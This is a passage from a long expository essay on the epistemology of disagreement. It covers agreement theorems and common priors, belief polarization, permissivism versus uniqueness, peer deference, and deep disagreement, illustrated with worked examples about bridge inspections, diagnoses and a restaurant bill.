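People can also agree without having combined what they know. In a third game of Liang's, again with four cards, the players estimate the probability that the card is a 1 or a 4. Carly learns whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob learns whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. The card is the 1. Both say 1/2, as they would for any card, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other. If Carly had said "it's a 1 or a 2", Bob would have known it was the 1.

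*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) identifies a condition that excludes such cases. If each expert's information is worth less to someone who already has the other's, then experts who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything. The last game doesn't meet this condition, because each player's information is useless alone but decisive when combined. Two specialists from different fields may well have information of this kind, so they should compare their evidence even when their conclusions match.

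### How long the conversation takes

Perhaps real people disagree only because the conversation would take too long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected so, and set out to show it. In fact, Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), proved nearly the reverse. Let ε be the gap in credence that the parties are willing to tolerate, and δ the chance of failure that they will accept. Then

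messages needed ≤ 1/(δε²)

The limit on the number of messages needed does not depend on how much each person knows. Two people who want to come within 25 percentage points of each other, with a probability of at least 75%, need at most 1/(0.25 × 0.0625) = 64 messages. Aaronson says the world would be a remarkably different place if any two people could get that close on the future rise in sea level after an hour's conversation.

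The proof relies on a rational person's credence moving unpredictably. If she could foresee that it would rise, she would raise it now. As long as the parties are more than ε apart, each message is likely to move a credence by about that much, and a credence that moves unpredictably in steps of ε between 0 and 1 reaches one end after about 1/ε² steps. A similar bound holds if each party says only whether her credence is "high", "low" or "medium" relative to what an onlooker would expect. Aaronson also showed that people with limited computing power could imitate such a conversation, though he concedes that his procedure needs far too many steps to be practical. *Agreeing to disagree politically* notes that the bound no longer holds if new evidence arrives from outside while the parties are talking.

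Suppose a man thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and his friend is about to tell him that she puts it at 90%. If they have a common prior, then according to Aaronson she should expect him to move to 90% on average. He might end up at 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows. Hardly anyone enters an argument expecting the other person to move that far. People who expect an opponent to move by a few points at most are treating him as someone who has a different prior or will not listen.

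It is harder to show that a particular pair of people is being irrational. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 2023 that any finite sequence of opinions could be the start of a rational dialogue, provided nobody claims certainty. One speaker can repeatedly say 3/4 and the other 1/4, and then they can suddenly agree. An observer with only the transcript cannot show that either was unreasonable. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis regard certainty as "tantamount to claiming a proof". If one speaker claims 100% certainty and the other does not immediately agree, at least one of them is not rational.

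These two results are compatible because Aaronson's is about what the parties should expect, whereas Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis choose the possibilities to fit the transcript. A long stalemate is therefore possible but improbable. By Aaronson's bound, two people with a common prior can assign at most a 1% chance to staying more than 50 points apart throughout 400 messages. Stalemates throughout a profession are hard to explain if everyone has the same prior, although a single one proves little.

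### Cowen and Hanson's charge of dishonesty

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson regard it as a robust result that honest truth-seekers with a common prior should not knowingly disagree. Yet people do so constantly. Cowen and Hanson think that random influences on belief, together with people's prior belief that they reason better than others, could explain most of this disagreement. But people criticise others for favouring themselves in this way, so Cowen and Hanson infer that typical disagreements are dishonest, because people are breaking a standard they themselves uphold.

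Aaronson mentions an often-cited study in which 94% of professors considered themselves better than their average colleague. Someone who dismisses an equally qualified opponent, and can say only that the opponent must have made a mistake somewhere, is probably relying on a prior that favors their own judgment.

People might be excused for disagreeing because they can't do all the calculations a true Bayesian would. *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (Hanson, 2003) considers two people with a common prior who lack the computing power to use it properly, but who agree that their estimates meet certain simple tests of consistency. They can agree to disagree about a question only if they also agree to disagree about an average error, which does not depend on how the world turns out. Hanson argues that their dispute therefore rests on whose estimates are off, rather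 than on different information about the question.

Still, the charge of dishonesty is too broad. Ruth gave consistency a lot of weight when she compared the old theory with the new one, perhaps because she had seen exciting theories collapse. She can do this without thinking that she reasons better than Omar. Cowen and Hanson could reply that the collapses are evidence, which Omar should take into account once he hears about them, and that if he still disagrees, either he or Ruth is at fault. But this follows only if Ruth and Omar would have agreed before either of them had any evidence. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the assumption of identical priors problematic, and observe that people often still disagree about the value of a project after thorough briefing and joint deliberation. The charge therefore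 depends on whether rational people must have a common prior.

### Where priors come from

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), the economist Stephen Morris found the case for a common prior weak. Economists accept that two rational people can have different tastes. The standard theory of rational choice treats probabilities as personal in much the same way, and it does not require two people to start with the same ones. Morris also rejected the worry that a theory without a common prior could explain any outcome.

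Defenders of the assumption ask what made the priors differ. As Aaronson reports Cowen and Hanson's argument, if the answer is different careers, then the two people had the same prior before their careers began, and what each learned at work is just evidence that the other lacks. If the answer is different friends or kindergarten teachers, the same reasoning applies to an earlier time. Eventually only genes are left to explain the difference, and the argument then asks how confident you should be in an opinion if you know that you would hold the opposite one with different genes.

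Hanson (2006) argues in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes* that people with an unusual prior have reason to think their beliefs are more accurate than other people's only if they have reason to think the process that produced their prior was substantially better at tracking the truth than the processes that produced other people's priors.

This demand is useful because people can sometimes investigate where a prior came from. Suppose the colleague who started at 50% spent his career investigating collapses. He has seen many cracked bridges and few sound ones, because he isn't called out to sound ones. He broke no rule by starting at 50%, but if the sceptic points out that his experience is skewed, he has a good reason to start lower. She might in turn have to admit that her figures come from the manufacturer.

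Aaronson doubts that the search for origins ends in a common prior. He first looked for a technical explanation of disagreement, but his own theorem ruled that out, and he concluded that the common-prior assumption was "fundamentally misguided". He writes that a Sunday school teacher is to some extent giving five-year-olds their priors, and that the children are not updating a shared prior over possible religions in response to what the teacher tells them.

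He also asks what could determine the one prior that everybody ought to have. Shared human genes can't, because a prior that covers everything must give some probability to being an extraterrestrial, and the extraterrestrial's must give some to being human, so there is no clear reason for the two priors to differ. Mathematics looks more promising, and one proposal makes a sequence of experiences more probable the shorter the computer program that would generate it. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, which is an arbitrary choice, and that choice can decide which of two about equally complex possibilities is more probable.

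Aaronson himself suggests that a person's prior is part of what makes him that person. Shakespeare's Caesar goes out on the Ides of March because he believes he is in no special danger, and no evidence led him to that belief. If he had thought otherwise, he would not have been Caesar. Aaronson argues against Hanson that Caesar could calculate what he would believe with somebody else's prior and still have no reason to adopt it. He does not mean that every prior is rational, since that would make the word "rational" meaningless.

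Aaronson explains well why people's priors differ, but less well why they should keep them. Saying "I would not be myself otherwise" doesn't help somebody who asks whether the bridge is safe. Hanson's condition is reasonable, but it can't guarantee agreement either, because the engineers' judgments about which process tracks the truth better also depend on their priors. Hanson responds by giving people a "pre-prior", a prior over all the priors they might have had, but the engineers could disagree about that too. Epistemologists dispute whether two different priors can both be reasonable, but nobody has shown that rational people must share a prior.

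### When evidence brings different priors together

Even if people start from different priors, the difference may not matter for long. The two engineers began 40 points apart and were less than one point apart after five alarms. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a far more general result. Liang explains that if two people agree on which events have zero probability, and on how probable each observation is under each hypothesis, their predictions about all future observations become and remain close as they watch the same observations accumulate.

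Liang illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. One person may first think the coin is probably fair, and another that it is probably loaded. After enough tosses, they will give nearly the same probability to any statement about the remaining tosses, such as "more than half will land heads."

The theorem applies only in the long run, with no limit on how long that may be. A sceptic who starts with a probability of one in a million needs ten independent alarms from the bridge scanner to pass 50%. She can get them quickly if she can repeat the scan every minute, but not if each observation takes a decade or the event can happen only once.

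People with different priors should at least expect evidence to narrow the gap, each by moving the other towards their own view. Liang sets out this result, from Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), and we can apply it to the engineers before the first scan. The colleague, who thinks the bridge is as likely to be cracked as not, puts the probability of an alarm at 50%. He knows that the sceptic's estimate will rise to 31% if the alarm sounds and fall to 3% if it doesn't, so he expects it to move, on average, from 10% to about 17%. She puts the probability of an alarm at only 26%. His estimate will rise to 80% if it sounds and fall to 20% if it doesn't, so she expects it to move, on average, from 50% to about 36%. Both can therefore be glad to pay for the scan, although its result will disappoint one of them.

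### When unlimited evidence is not enough

Blackwell and Dubins's result applies to predictions of what the parties will observe, and the parties may still disagree about what the observations mean. Liang presents an argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz that a little doubt about how to interpret the evidence can prevent agreement, no matter how much evidence there is.

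To see how, suppose that the engineers can scan the bridge as often as they like, and that the scanner is equally reliable on cracked and sound bridges. If it sounds on 90% of scans of a cracked bridge, it sounds on 10% of scans of a sound one. The sceptic is nearly sure that its reliability is close to 90% (between 85% and 95%), and her colleague that it is close to 70% (between 65% and 75%). But neither is dogmatic. Each reserves 1% of credence for the possibility that the reliability could be anything from 0% to 100%, with no value more likely than another. Their priors about the bridge are still 10% and 50%. After a very large number of scans, they hold these credences that it is cracked:

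| Share of scans with an alarm | Sceptic | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 50% |
| 70% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 50% |

No possible scan result brings the sceptic and her colleague into agreement. If alarms sound on 90% of scans, the sceptic sees what she expected from a cracked bridge. Her colleague did not expect that figure from either a cracked bridge or a sound one. The bridge might be cracked and the scanner better than he thought, or the bridge might be sound and the scanner wrong nine times out of ten. He had given both kinds of scanner the same small probability, so he still puts the chance of a cracked bridge at 50%. If alarms sound on 70% of scans, he sees what he expected from a cracked bridge, and the sceptic learns nothing about whether it is cracked.

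This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because after a million scans the engineers agree almost perfectly about how often the alarm will go off in the next million. But a cracked bridge with a good scanner would produce the same alarms as an intact bridge with a scanner that reads backwards, so the engineers can't distinguish the two from any number of alarms. They would have to test the scanner separately, on steel whose condition is known.

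If both engineers had been certain that the reliability was, say, 80%, they would have ended up agreeing. But such certainty can lead to absurd predictions. Liang points out that if the alarm sounded on every scan, a person with this certainty would become ever more confident that the bridge was cracked, while still predicting that a fifth of future scans would be silent. The simple model guarantees agreement by assuming that nobody doubts the instrument, but real experts do doubt their instruments, and they should.

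### When the same evidence moves people apart

Psychologists have often treated it as a sign of bias when two people with opposing views see the same evidence and both become more confident. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp argued in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that whether this is biased depends on what else the people believe. If two people agree how probable the evidence is when the claim is true and when it is false, Bayes' rule moves them in the same direction. But if what the evidence implies about the claim depends on something else they disagree about, Bayes' rule can move them in opposite directions.

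Suppose two surgeons want to know whether a new operation is better than the old one. Both think the new operation's success rate is equally likely to be 40%, 60% or 80%. The first is confident that the old operation succeeds in 50% of cases, and therefore gives the new one a two-thirds chance of being better. The second is confident that the old operation succeeds in 70% of cases, and gives the new one a one-third chance. A very large trial then establishes that the new operation succeeds in 60% of cases. Both surgeons accept this result, but the first is now sure that the new operation is better, and the second is sure that it is worse.

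A second trial of the new operation would be useless. The surgeons should look at the records of the old operation, which they may not think to do while arguing about the new one.

Jern, Chang and Kemp used diagrams of how hypotheses and evidence depend on one another to work out when careful reasoners' beliefs should move apart, move closer together or move in the same direction. They applied the analysis to several earlier studies of polarization and ran their own experiment, in which people tended to revise their beliefs in the directions the analysis predicted. Some people who become more extreme after reading a balanced report are surely just ignoring the half they dislike, but nobody can identify them from the divergence alone.

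### Pooling evidence without a common prior

People with different priors can still learn from each other's opinions. Suppose the colleague scans the bridge on his own and tells the sceptic only that he is now at 80%. She knows that he started at 50%, so she can work out that his evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4, and she moves to 31%, as if she had heard the alarm herself.

She had to know his prior. If she had assumed that he also started at 10%, she would have inferred that his evidence was strong enough to raise the odds from 1:9 to 4:1, a likelihood ratio of 36, and moved to 80% herself. When an expert gives only a conclusion, listeners have to guess how much of it comes from evidence and how much from the prior, so it is better to state both.

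Once the sceptic has made the correct adjustment, the engineers have the same evidence about the scan, and each knows what the other thinks and why. If they have also discussed the rust and the design, and still keep their different starting points, neither has any more evidence to offer. Repeating the figures won't help, because the sceptic has already learned all she can about the bridge from her colleague's 80%. He can still try to persuade her that her starting point was poor, for example by asking where it came from. She might also wonder whether a competent colleague's different starting point is itself a reason to change her own.

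## Whether the same evidence can support two answers, and when to defer

The sceptical engineer ended at 31% and her colleague at 80%, although they had pooled everything they knew about the bridge. Both figures can be reasonable only if the same evidence can justify more than one attitude to a claim. Uniqueness is the view that it never can, while permissivism is the view that it sometimes can. If permissivism is right, two people can share all their evidence, respond to it rationally and still disagree.

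*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) defends permissivism with an example from Gideon Rosen. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it is hard to believe that everyone on the losing side is irrational. Alvin Goldman objects that two people rarely have exactly the same evidence. Schoenfield answers that palaeontologists get the relevant evidence from books and papers they can all read. If every small difference in experience counted, we couldn't say that a palaeontologist knows more about dinosaurs than a philosopher does, because the philosopher might have visited more grocery stores in Ohio. This answers the objection for trivial differences, but a palaeontologist who has spent twenty years digging in one place has probably learned things that never got into her papers. Some disputes that look permissive may therefore come from different evidence.

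Uniqueness also seems to require too much precision. Someone who sees one black raven after another will at some point be justified in believing that all ravens are black, and a defender of uniqueness has to say that this happens at an exact number, perhaps 28. Schoenfield doubts that being rational could enable anyone to find that number. Christensen (2007), who is attracted to uniqueness, notes in *Epistemology of Disagreement* that the one rational attitude could be a range of credences instead of a single figure. Schoenfield thinks this doesn't help, because the evidence would still have to support exactly one range.

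### The pill that picks a belief at random

Roger White, a leading defender of uniqueness, argues that permissivism makes reasoning pointless. Suppose a juror thinks that, given the evidence, it is equally rational to believe that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She can study the evidence for a week, or she can pick at random between two pills, one that will make her believe he is guilty and one that will make her believe he is innocent. Either way, she will end up with a belief that the evidence permits. White asks why she should expect a week of study to bring her closer to the truth than the pill would.

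Schoenfield's reply appeals to a person's standards of reasoning, the way she weighs evidence. Having standards involves thinking that they tend to lead to true beliefs. If the pill changes the juror's belief but not her standards, she may end up believing something her own standards count against. If it changes her standards too, she will be satisfied afterwards, but she does not now expect the new standards to lead her to true beliefs as reliably as her present ones. In both cases she has a reason to study the evidence rather than take the pill.

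The obvious objection is that a person needs a reason to trust her own standards over others she admits are just as rational. Schoenfield concedes that such a person has no reason independent of her own standards. But a believer in uniqueness is no better off, since she can't show that her standards are the only rational ones without using them. In a note, Schoenfield also concedes that among people with rational standards, those whose standards lead them to more truths are "just lucky".

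Christensen gives an example in which that concession is hard to maintain. Two doctors in the same practice examine a very sick patient, and only two diagnoses are plausible. Diagnosis A is simpler, and diagnosis B fits the data slightly better. One doctor cares more about simplicity and puts A at 65%. Her colleague cares more about fit and puts A at 35%. They talk until neither has anything to add. The treatment for A is excruciatingly painful, but would be worth it if A really were 65% likely. Christensen thinks the first doctor can't say that her colleague's 35% has just as much support as her own 65%, and then order the painful treatment because 65% happens to be her opinion. He argues that if she thinks her colleague's way of weighing evidence generally leads to equally accurate beliefs, she has no reason to think her own belief is more accurate this time, unless she is counting on luck.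 If she doesn't think so, she should stop calling it equally rational.

Schoenfield's reply answers the pill objection, because the juror does have a reason to prefer studying the evidence. It helps the doctor less, because her colleague, unlike the random pill, has a record of diagnoses. If that record is as good as hers, she can't go on believing that her own standards are more reliable. Where no such record exists, she can consistently trust her standards, though the patient might reasonably object to treatment that depends on her luck.

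Other philosophers also dispute White's case. *On “Epistemic Permissiveness”* reconstructs his arguments against the view that the same evidence can permit both belief and disbelief, and finds that they fail. People often defend uniqueness by saying that rationality should aim at truth, but *Doxastic Permissiveness and the Promise of Truth* argues that the more weight one gives to truth, the harder uniqueness is to defend.

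On Schoenfield's view, a person should refuse a pill that would change her standards, but she needn't worry if she learns that she took one years ago and it gave her rational standards. Schoenfield acknowledges that this is odd. Many people are in roughly the position of someone who took the pill years ago. The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, where he came to believe that some sentences are true purely because of what their words mean, and he later realised that he would have rejected this if he had gone to Harvard. Schoenfield thinks that such a discovery should worry someone only if it suggests that he reasoned badly. She is less sure that Cohen needn't worry than she is about people with a religious upbringing, because a belief acquired in graduate school is more likely to clash with standards the person already had.

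### Fault without a findable mistake

If uniqueness is true, at least one of the two doctors has responded to the evidence less than rationally. The same goes for any dispute between people who have the same evidence, including the engineers, whose different priors could not both be right. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* examines the costs of accepting uniqueness, but also argues that permissivism delivers less than its supporters promise in many philosophical disputes.

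But someone can be less than rational without making a mistake that either party could find by checking. Rosen expects that if a position is unreasonable, someone can locate the fault, for example by naming a principle that its holders reject and that seems crazy to reject. Christensen disagrees. He thinks David Hume showed that we can't justify our basic ways of reasoning to someone who doesn't already accept them, so a doctor may be right that her colleague weighs evidence badly and still be unable to prove it.

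So whichever view is true, the doctors can disagree without being able to find a mistake. If permissivism is true, there may be no mistake. If uniqueness is true, one of them is at fault, but checking won't reveal which. A doctor who accepts uniqueness therefore has to take seriously, when a colleague disagrees, that she may be the one at fault.

### The restaurant bill

Christensen's best-known example is simpler than the case of the doctors. Five friends go out to dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them work out each person's share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times before, and when they have disagreed, each has been right about half the time. Neither is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks that each should now give $43 and $45 roughly equal credence. This doesn't give either of them a reason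 to believe that the answer is $44.

He bases this on a principle of independence, under which I should set aside my own reasoning about the disputed question when deciding who has probably gone wrong. I can't say "It's $43, so she must have slipped", because she could argue the same way from $45. I can use other facts, such as that she is drunk or that an answer fails a check more reliable than mental arithmetic. For example, I could ignore her answer if she had said each share was $450, which is more than the whole bill.

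In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) reaches the same conclusion, which he calls the equal weight view. When you learn that someone disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been beforehand about a disagreement of this kind. If you would have given yourself a 50% chance of being right, you should now be 50% confident. If you would have expected your friend to be the one in error in four-fifths of your disagreements in hot weather, and it is hot, you should be 80% confident.

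Elga argues that any other policy lets people conclude without good reason that they are better judges than those who disagree with them. Imagine that you and a friend judge 100 close races between two horses, disagree about every one and never see the official results. You began by thinking that you were equally good judges. If it is reasonable to be 70% confident in your own verdict each time, you should conclude that you were right about 70 times and your friend about 30. You would then believe that you are the better judge, with no evidence except that she disagreed with you.

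Thomas Kelly objected that this account leaves out the evidence itself. In 2005 he argued that if one person has judged the evidence correctly and the other has not, the one who got it right may keep her belief. To support this, he imagined two worlds that contain the same arguments about a philosophical puzzle. Philosophers are evenly split over the answer in one world and all happen to agree in the other. Kelly thought that a student who knows the arguments should be equally confident in both worlds, because the arguments are the same. He later took the milder view that a peer's opinion is also evidence, but has to be weighed along with the evidence both people started from.

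Christensen replies that the student in the divided world has learned something, because although everyone knows they might have misjudged an argument, actual disagreement makes it more probable that they have. He adds that if Kelly's argument justified ignoring one dinner companion, it would equally justify ignoring seventeen expert calculators who all got $45. A diner who did that would be grossly irrational, even if $43 turned out to be correct.

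Christensen is right about the diner case, but Kelly's point still matters. If neither friend revises their view, Christensen himself says that the one who added wrongly has made two errors and the other only one. Kelly's 2005 rule reflects that difference but is hard to use, since each friend will think they got it right.

Moderation also looks easy in the restaurant case because somebody has made a mistake that the friends can find. Suppose the bill was $179 and both friends rounded the tip to $36. The total is $215, or $43 each. The friend who got $45 carried an extra ten and made the total $225. She accepts the rules of addition, so she will see the error and give up her answer once they go through the sum. The friends therefore need Christensen's advice only until they check the arithmetic, and their disagreement is useful mainly because it gives them a reason to check.

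### When the parties differ in premises

The doctors can't settle their disagreement by checking a calculation. They have gone through the reasoning together, and each can see where the other gives more weight to simplicity or to fit. Christensen still thinks they should move towards each other's diagnosis. If the first doctor knew that her colleague was slightly more reliable than she is, he argues, she should lean towards her colleague's diagnosis, even if she still found her own reasoning persuasive. Since she should move more than halfway when her colleague is slightly more reliable, he argues that she should move about halfway when they are equally reliable.

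Schoenfield thinks the advice changes completely in such cases. In the restaurant case, I have grounds to suspect that I reasoned badly, so I should lose confidence. If my peer and I have both reasoned well from different standards, I have no such grounds and can keep my belief. She says a permissivist should defer to an expert only if the expert knows more, reasons well, and weighs evidence as the permissivist does. An atheist may grant that the local priest knows far more about the Bible and still not defer to him about whether Jesus performed miracles.

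Christensen once thought that the case for moving towards a peer's view depended heavily on uniqueness. In an interview with Marshall, in *Disagreement*, he says he has "completely changed" his mind. He imagines two equally trained meteorologists with the same data, one confident that it will rain tomorrow and the other that it won't. An oracle tells them that both forecasts are perfectly rational, because rationality is very permissive. But in their past disagreements, the second meteorologist has been right at least as often as the first. Nobody has cast doubt on the first meteorologist's rationality, but she should surely become less confident of rain, because what matters is how often each of them turns out to be right.

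This seems correct, and it limits Schoenfield's exemption. Two forecasters with different standards can compare their scores, which should count for more than their faith in their own standards. The atheist and the priest can't do this, because they have no agreed list of past miracles to be scored against. The exemption is most plausible where people never learn the truth, or learn it too late, but those are also the cases where people most easily overrate themselves.

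Elga has a different reason for thinking his advice won't apply to many deep disputes. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. Ann considers Beth intelligent, honest and well informed. To decide how far to trust Beth on this question, Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion. But the two have also argued about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how important rights are, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these. She therefore thinks Beth is less likely than she is to be right about abortion, and doesn't count her as a peer on that question.

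Suppose Ann estimates that Beth would be right in only 20% of their disagreements on controversial issues. If Ann was 70% confident before they spoke, then on Elga's view she should now be 80% confident, because Beth's disagreement is evidence that Ann is right. If Beth thinks the same of Ann, she will become more confident too. Elga uses this to answer the objection that equal weight would make people spineless, forcing them to suspend judgement on nearly everything controversial. He notes that the people we count as peers on such issues tend to agree with us already.

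Elga's argument accurately describes how people treat their opponents, but it is not very comforting. It lets Ann set aside only the disputed question and keep her views on the connected ones while she judges Beth. This allows a person who is wrong about all the connected questions to dismiss everyone who is right. Ann could instead set aside the whole cluster, but she would then have little to go on except Beth's intelligence, honesty and knowledge, and by those measures they are equals. If some of the connected questions can be tested, the parties do better to ask who has been right about those. If none can, the equal weight view will not bring them to agree, and they will have to argue about the connected questions themselves, such as those about souls and rights.

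### Deference is not persuasion

Suppose the two doctors follow Christensen's advice and both move to 50%. They now agree, and may both decide to avoid the painful treatment, but neither has learned anything about the patient. Weatherson points out that this is strange, because on the equal weight view I should move towards a friend's conclusion even though I have examined her reasons for it and found them inadequate.

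Christensen accepts that a peer's opinion is an unusual kind of evidence, because it bears on the diagnosis only indirectly, through how reliable my thinking about the diagnosis is. In the card games, Carly could learn something from Bob's number about a card she hadn't seen. The two doctors have seen all the same facts, so the first doctor can learn from the colleague's 35% only that a competent person weighs them differently.

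Deference can therefore replace persuasion when people need an agreed figure, but it doesn't remove the cause of the dispute. One doctor still cares more about simplicity and the other about fit, so the next patient with similar symptoms will divide them again. If the second doctor instead showed that simple diagnoses had usually turned out wrong in cases like this one, the first might give simplicity less weight, and they would start closer together next time. She could reject that reason, for example because she thought the past cases were too different, but it would at least be a reason about medicine.

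Philosophers also disagree about deference itself, which is a problem for those who recommend it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, argues that a rule of always moving toward the views of trusted advisers can produce incoherent advice when the dispute is about the rule itself. He proposes moving toward their views on many matters, but not on disagreement itself. Christensen makes no such exception. He told Marshall that because so many excellent philosophers reject his view, the view implies that he should not be highly confident in it. He also said he suspects he is a little more confident than it allows.

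### What happens if everyone defers

Elga considers the complaint that if I have 99 peers, my own careful thinking will count for only a hundredth of my final view, so I might as well take a poll. He accepts that my thinking would count for that little. If 99 people I regard as equals independently reach the same answer to a sum, and I reach a different one, I should become extremely confident that they are right.

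How reliable a majority is depends on how independently its members judge. If 99 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they work separately, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 98 of them copy the first to speak, the majority will be right 60% of the time. A community in which people defer before they have thought for themselves will look more united and know less. An outsider who counts heads will overestimate the evidence, because many of the opinions are copies.

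Deference may also weaken research. Kuhn suggests that differing judgements spread a community's risk, and Christensen grants that a field might find more truths if its members were opinionated, since they might work harder. But Christensen maintains that their confidence would still be irrational, like that of a philosopher who writes better papers because he has an inflated view of his own talent.

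Refusing to defer also has a drawback. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* describes two equally expert palaeontologists, Jack and Jill, who disagree. If Jack can dismiss Jill's opinion, her disagreement gives him no reason to re-examine his position, look for more evidence or improve his methods.

Jack could mostly avoid both problems by keeping two figures, much as an expert can report a prior separately from the evidence. The doctor who cares about simplicity might say that she reads the evidence as 65% in favour of diagnosis A, but that after hearing her colleague she would treat the patient as if it were 50%. Her colleague can still dispute the 65%, and anyone who later pools several doctors' opinions can use it without counting her colleague's view twice.

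## When standards of evidence or the costs of error are in dispute

The two doctors can compare their records because both think that past diagnoses show who is more reliable. Two people who disagree about what counts as good evidence may have no comparison they would both accept. Even people who read the evidence the same way can disagree about whether it is strong enough to act on. For example, one doctor may worry mainly about giving an unnecessary, painful treatment, while the other worries about leaving a disease untreated.

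### When people share too little to argue

Robert Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, held that people can argue only if they already agree about a great deal. In his example, a driver running errands wants to pick up the fish last, while his companion wants to go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream doesn't melt. They can argue about this because both know where the shops are and prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream, though neither needs to say so.

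They also need shared procedures. If two baseball fans disagree about who hit more triples last year, they look it up. Record books can contain errors, but Fogelin thinks we would dismiss somebody who asked why anyone should trust them at all. Even calling someone "pig-headed" relies on common ground, since it means he is resisting reasons he would accept if he had less at stake.

Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between these background commitments. The parties may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous, and still disagree. One of his examples is the dispute over racial quotas. Opponents argue that quotas help some people whom prejudice never harmed, and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters reply that the white majority discriminated against black people as a group, so the claim for redress is also one group's claim against another. Both sides can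 accept the same history and statistics, but they disagree about whether groups, as well as individuals, can have moral claims. Fogelin admits he sees no way to decide between them.

Fogelin doubts that it would help the disputants much to discuss this premise openly, because such a premise usually belongs to a whole system of beliefs and habits that support each other. But he thinks they can still have useful conversations on some subjects. For example, a man who thinks it impious to conserve natural resources because the second coming is near might still be an expert on short-term leases.

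Wright distinguishes a modest claim in Fogelin's paper, that argument cannot resolve some disputes, from a radical one, that these disputes cannot be resolved rationally at all. The radical claim needs more support than Fogelin gives it. Someone might change her mind for good reasons without losing an argument, for instance after years among people who live by the other view.

Fogelin credits his thesis to Ludwig Wittgenstein and quotes sections 608 to 612 of *On Certainty*, a book of Wittgenstein's late notes. Wittgenstein asks whether it is wrong for him to be guided by physics, and answers that this is precisely what we call a good ground. He then imagines people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist, and asks whether, if we call them wrong, we are using our own language-game, our practice of speaking and giving reasons, as a base from which to combat theirs. When two principles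 that cannot be reconciled meet, he writes, each man declares the other a fool and heretic. Wittgenstein would give the other man reasons, but "at the end of reasons comes persuasion," as when missionaries convert natives.

Kuhn and Wittgenstein mean different things by persuasion. Kuhn thinks it consists largely of good reasons that a person may decline. For Wittgenstein, it begins when there are no more reasons to give, and his example of the missionaries suggests that it may be no more than pressure or example. Fogelin asks why we shouldn't use the techniques of persuasion from the start if we have to resort to them in the end. He answers that people in an ordinary argument claim to rely on grounds that both sides accept, and we can hold them to that claim.

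It may still be possible to reason with the oracle's followers. If they ask it when to plant, and want a good harvest as much as the physicist does, both sides can compare the harvests. In *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, Godden similarly uses cases mainly from Wittgenstein to argue that reason sometimes helps to resolve deep disagreements.

### Suspending judgement

Two people can resolve a disagreement by both suspending judgement. Richard Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), uses this to answer Fogelin. Suppose two fans disagree about who won the 1955 World Series, and each finds support in a different but equally trustworthy encyclopedia. Until they have some reason to distrust one of the books, neither should hold an opinion. It doesn't matter which book each of them read first, or whether one of them has money on the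 answer. Feldman says that suspending judgement resolves their disagreement, even though it doesn't settle who won.

Feldman thinks people who disagree about the moral claims of groups are in the same position. Both should accept whichever side the considerations favour, or suspend judgement if they favour neither. Even if permissivism is right, each should grant that the other's view is acceptable, and he finds it hard to see what they would still disagree about. Schoenfield would answer that each can still expect her own standards to lead to the truth more often.

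Feldman and Fogelin are partly answering different questions. Feldman asks what the parties ought to believe, and he holds that a rational resolution can exist even if they are too stubborn or confused to reach it. Fogelin also asks whether argument can bring them to a resolution. Henderson (2020) points out that one can read Fogelin as mainly concerned with the role of common ground in argument. On that reading, Feldman's reply leaves much of the problem unsolved, because someone whose standards favour her own side will not see the evidence as balanced.

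Suspending judgement also doesn't settle what to do. Feldman grants that people have to act and governments have to adopt policies. A university must either use quotas or not, even if its governors have suspended judgement.

### Practical reasons for a standard of evidence

Michael Lynch, in *Truth and Freedom*, calls a principle about evidence fundamental if every defence of it has to assume it. For example, we can't show that our senses are reliable without using them. A circular defence gives someone who doubts the principle no reason to accept it, so Lynch concludes that people can't settle disagreements about fundamental principles with evidence. But if two people need a common standard, they may be able to argue about which one to use without first agreeing which one leads to the truth.

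He has in mind creationists who hold that scripture is a better guide than science to the age of the earth. Reminding them that science helps us build bridges and make medicines does little good, because they agree and use it for those purposes themselves. They deny only that it should be the final authority on the earth's age.

So Lynch looks for practical reasons, which *In Praise of Reason*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his book of the same name, describes as moral and prudential. He proposes a game in which players choose which methods of inquiry to favour in the schools and research grants of another world. They will later live in that world, but they don't know what position they will have there or which methods will turn out to be reliable. Lynch expects them to reject any method that only an inner circle can use, because they might not belong to it, and to choose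 methods such as observation and experiment, which anyone can use, repeat and check.

This is a good reason to teach science in public schools, but a creationist can reject it without making a mistake. To play the game, she would have to set aside what she thinks she knows about which methods are reliable. The game also wouldn't help two scientists who disagree about whether a laboratory experiment or a survey is the better guide, since both methods are public. They could still use the idea of choosing without knowing who will benefit, by agreeing on what each kind of study must show before either sees any results.

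### How often experts disagree this deeply

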